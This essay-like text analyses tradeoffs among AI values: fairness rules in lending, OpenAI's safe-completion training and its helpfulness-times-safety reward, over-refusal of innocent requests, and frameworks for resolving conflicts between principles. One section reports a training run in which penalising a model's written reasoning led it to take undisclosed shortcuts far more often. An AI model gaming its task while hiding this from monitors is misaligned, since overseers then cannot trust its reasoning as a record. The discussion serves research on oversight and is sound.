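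The 2015 judgment still allows disparate-impact claims about mortgages and other housing matters. In January, the housing department proposed repealing its own regulation on such claims. Georgetown Law's *What HUD’s Disparate Impact Proposal Means for Housing Justice* explains that this would leave the courts to interpret the statute. Fourteen state attorneys general announced in September that they would keep enforcing civil rights protections (Smith 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). Civil rights and housing groups are also challenging the credit rule in two federal courts. The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed the more recent case on 29 October (Rouzer 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

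New Jersey has moved in the opposite direction. Its rule of December 2025 covers automated decisions, and mortgage lenders sued to block it in September. *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule* (Romero, 2026) describes their complaint, in which they argue that the rule makes a lender prove that no less discriminatory way of reaching its goal existed. Both the Justice Department's approach and New Jersey's involve fairness and accuracy, but they differ over who should bear the uncertainty. If experts cannot agree whether a fairer model would be as accurate, the existing model would stand under the Justice Department's approach but fall under New Jersey's, if the lenders describe the rule correctly.

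### When a chatbot could answer in part

Refusing a request protects the public but leaves the person who asked without help. Developers have long trained models to either answer a request or refuse it. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah et al., 2025) describes how OpenAI changed this for GPT-5. The paper begins with two requests for the same technical details about igniting a pyrotechnic material from a distance, one worded like an engineering problem and the other more suspiciously. An earlier model, o3, answered the first in full and refused the second. GPT-5 withheld the figures when given the engineering version but pointed the user to safety standards, manufacturers' data and certified equipment.

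In the first stage of training, the model learns from examples of three kinds of response: a full answer, a general answer that leaves out dangerous detail, and a refusal that gives a reason and suggests something else. In the next stage it produces its own answers, and reward models score each one from 0 to 1 for safety and for helpfulness. The reward is the product of the two scores:

reward = helpfulness × safety.

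A completely unsafe answer gets no reward, however helpful it is. A bare refusal gets a small reward, and a refusal with useful suggestions gets a larger one. An answer that dominates another gets at least as high a reward.

Yuan and colleagues describe the goal as maximising helpfulness while strictly adhering to the safety policy, but their formula multiplies the safety and helpfulness scores. A fully compliant answer with a helpfulness score of 0.5 gets a reward of 0.5, while one that slightly breaks the policy, scoring 0.8 for safety and 0.9 for helpfulness, gets 0.72. Training therefore favours the second answer, giving up some safety for more help. A strict constraint would give no reward to any answer below a minimum safety score.

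To measure the effect of the change, the researchers trained two otherwise similar models, one to refuse and one to give safe completions. They tested both on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, with four answers to each prompt. The safe-completion model was safer on *dual-use* requests, which may be innocent or harmful, and about equally safe on clearly benign and clearly malicious ones. Its safe answers were slightly more helpful than the other model's on dual-use and benign requests. On malicious requests, they scored more than a point higher for helpfulness on a scale from 1 to 4.

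That last gain partly reflects the scale, on which a hard refusal scores 1 and safety education scores 2. The gain matters most to people whose innocent requests look malicious, and the researchers acknowledge that their classifier tends to err by labeling such requests malicious.

Human reviewers compared answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, and OpenAI also compared the two commercial models:

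| Comparison | Rated safe | Judged more helpful |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal-trained test model | 87% | 30% |
| Safe-completion test model | 90% | 53% |
| o3 (refusals) | 85% | 32% |
| GPT-5 Thinking (safe completions) | 90% | 56% |

The test models give better evidence about the method, because GPT-5 also differs from o3 in its design, training data and general ability.

In the necessity test, refusal training is the measure under review and safe completion is the proposed milder alternative. On nearly all these results, safe completion would meet the requirement that an alternative be equally effective. The exception is malicious requests about illicit behaviour, where the automated grader marked slightly more answers as unsafe from the safe-completion test model than from the refusal-trained one. A German judge who insisted that an alternative be clearly equivalent in every respect could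 reject safe completion for that reason.

Yuan and colleagues answer that the additional failures are probably less serious, since unsafe answers from safe-completion models were generally less harmful. Suppose 100 malicious requests used to produce ten unsafe answers, four of them seriously harmful, and now produce eleven, two of them seriously harmful. The new method is less safe if we count all violations, but safer if we care mainly about serious harm. To judge the two methods equally effective overall, we have to decide how many minor failures are as bad as a serious one.

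OpenAI had also changed its definition of a violation. Under the old policy, models had to refuse requests for "advice or instructions" about wrongdoing. Under the new one, an answer is unsafe if it would materially lower the barrier to harm, so a broad overview of how car thieves work is now permissible. A model can therefore look safer because the definition changed. The human reviewers are a useful check on this, since they judged safety without seeing the policy and still rated the new method at least as safe. But they may have missed cases where a general answer contained the very information an expert criminal lacked.

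Whether the milder option exists also depends on what the model can do. Yuan and colleagues consider outright refusal appropriate for early models such as the first GPT-4 in 2023, but think newer reasoning models can handle a more nuanced policy. The same refusal may therefore have been necessary in 2023 but unnecessary two years later.

*ALTSTEER* (2026) takes a more cautious approach. It preserves the boundary between requests a model answers and requests it refuses, and steers the refusals towards explanations and constructive alternatives. If the boundary really stays the same and the suggestions are harmless, the model becomes more helpful without becoming less safe, and nobody has to weigh helpfulness against safety. The gain is limited because a researcher whose legitimate question was already refused still gets no answer.

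Under OpenAI's revised policy, the model should give the less restrictive response in most borderline cases, offering a general summary or general best practices instead of refusing. But if a user states a clear intention to cause harm, the model should refuse even if the information is general and otherwise allowed. If the user can get the same information by asking again without the threat, the refusal adds little safety and is hard to defend as necessary. One can still defend it by appealing to another value, for example that a company should not knowingly help someone who plans an attack. Anthropic had described a related preference in its February 2025 system card for Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Yuan and colleagues summarise it as a preference for responses that both complied with policy and were more helpful.

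### Conflicts among AI principles

Besides helpfulness and safety, many published lists of the values that developers promise to respect include fairness, privacy, accuracy and explainability, and these can conflict. In 2019 Jess Whittlestone and colleagues distinguished true dilemmas, where two values cannot both be satisfied, from false ones, where a further option would serve both. They also described dilemmas that exist only because of current technology or limited resources. The filter resolves a false dilemma if someone has included the further option among those being compared. Maksim Karliuk has since proposed using the legal principle of proportionality to settle conflicts among AI principles.

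Sanderson, Schleiger and colleagues (2024), in *Resolving Ethics Trade-offs in Implementing Responsible AI*, compare five approaches. The crudest is to pick the most important principle and let it win, which can leave one value much worse off for no gain in the other. Another comes from engineering and lists how each design choice affects each value. Their example is a bank that identifies customers by voice. Replacing an older statistical model with a neural network raises accuracy by 5 percent but makes decisions harder to explain. Adding pictures of customers' faces raises accuracy by 10 percent but reduces privacy. If the gains add up, the bank has four designs:

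| Design | Gain in accuracy | Explainability | Privacy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, voice | 0 | Higher | Higher |
| Neural network, voice | 5% | Lower | Higher |
| Older model, voice and face | 10% | Higher | Lower |
| Neural network, voice and face | 15% | Lower | Lower |

None of the designs dominates another. If the bank ignored explainability, each neural network would dominate the older model that uses the same data, and the two older models would drop out. A developer who never thought of explainability would see the neural networks as an obvious improvement, while a customer who wanted to know why the bank locked her out would see a tradeoff.

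A third approach accepts infringing one principle to reduce some risk, then adds safeguards. The bank might collect face images to keep out impostors and protect the images with extra security. Under the necessity test, the bank would first check whether it could keep out impostors equally well without the images.

The fourth approach scores each design on several characteristics and adds the weighted scores. Sanderson and colleagues call equal weights "non-informative", but equal weights still determine how large a gain on one characteristic makes up for a loss on another, and that amount depends on how the developer scaled the scores.

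The approach closest to the proportionality test comes from medical ethics and sets six conditions for overriding one principle in favour of another. The override must have a realistic chance of achieving its purpose (similar to suitability) and must infringe the other principle as little as that purpose allows (similar to necessity). Developers must also have a stronger justification for the principle they favour and have no morally preferable alternative, and they must minimise negative effects and treat everyone affected impartially.

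The condition about morally preferable alternatives is much stricter than the necessity test. A developer can meet the necessity test by checking that no other design protects privacy better at the same level of accuracy. To say that no alternative is morally preferable, she also has to compare designs that are better on one value and worse on another. Sanderson and colleagues note that developers can reach different results, since one team may maximise total benefit while another puts the worst-off first.

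In *PRISM*, Diamond (2025) assigns much of this comparison to the AI system. A language model considers a problem from seven moral viewpoints, ranging from immediate survival to highly integrative reasoning, then combines the results and mediates the remaining conflicts. Diamond calls the method "Pareto-inspired" and wants it to avoid sacrificing any viewpoint disproportionately.

That goal requires more than Pareto-optimality, because an answer can be Pareto-optimal while serving one viewpoint perfectly and ignoring the other six. The filter also removes few answers when there are seven objectives. If ten candidate answers had random, independent scores, more than nine would survive on average. Real viewpoints overlap, so the filter can remove more than that, but PRISM still relies mostly on the mediation stage to choose among answers. It records the tradeoffs made at that stage, so people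 can at least inspect and dispute them.

### A shortcut that disappears from view

The bank could have discovered the missing value by asking its customers, but sometimes the change that causes a loss also hides it. In its October 2026 report *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, Google describes a training run in which it accidentally applied a shortcut penalty to a model's written reasoning. Shortcuts that the model openly discussed fell by 61 percent, but the share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them rose from 11.2 to 36.4 percent.

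Suppose a developer had compared this model with an unpenalised one only on the quality of its work and the number of shortcuts in its written reasoning. If their work was equally good, the penalised model would have seemed to dominate, and the filter would have discarded the other. But the unpenalised model's reasoning was a more complete record of its shortcuts, which is valuable to anyone supervising it. Neither model dominates when the comparison includes the completeness of that record.

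The penalty would also have appeared to pass the suitability test, because the number it was supposed to reduce did fall. A developer could discover the problem only by detecting shortcuts another way, such as by examining what the model did as well as what it wrote. Google cites the episode as a reason not to penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

### Who sets the weights

Once the dominated designs have been removed, someone has to choose among the rest. Sanderson and colleagues divide this choice among three levels. Governments and industry bodies set standards, organisations adopt policies, and the people who build a system apply both to it. If an organisation has no policy, individual team members settle the tradeoffs according to their own knowledge and preferences, perhaps without noticing.

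OpenAI's researchers set an exchange rate between helpfulness and safety when they multiplied the two scores. If they had squared the safety score first, the answer that slightly broke the policy would have earned 0.9 × 0.64, or about 0.58, instead of 0.72, and some winning answers would have lost. They also asked human reviewers which of two answers struck the better balance, and the reviewers usually preferred safe completions. This is useful evidence about public opinion, but the reviewers could only choose between two finished models, not ask for a different exchange rate.

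In employment, the Justice Department's opinion gives businesses wide freedom to define their own goals. An employer can therefore keep a hiring model with a large gap between groups if it is even slightly cheaper to run than an alternative with a smaller gap. A court whose test included a balancing stage could ask whether the saving justified the gap.

Some of these choices can be left to the people they affect. The bank could let each customer decide whether to log in by voice alone or add a picture of her face for more security. A loan applicant can't make such a choice, because the lender has to judge everyone by the same model. Unless a legislature or a court intervenes, the lender decides how much accuracy to give up to treat groups more equally.
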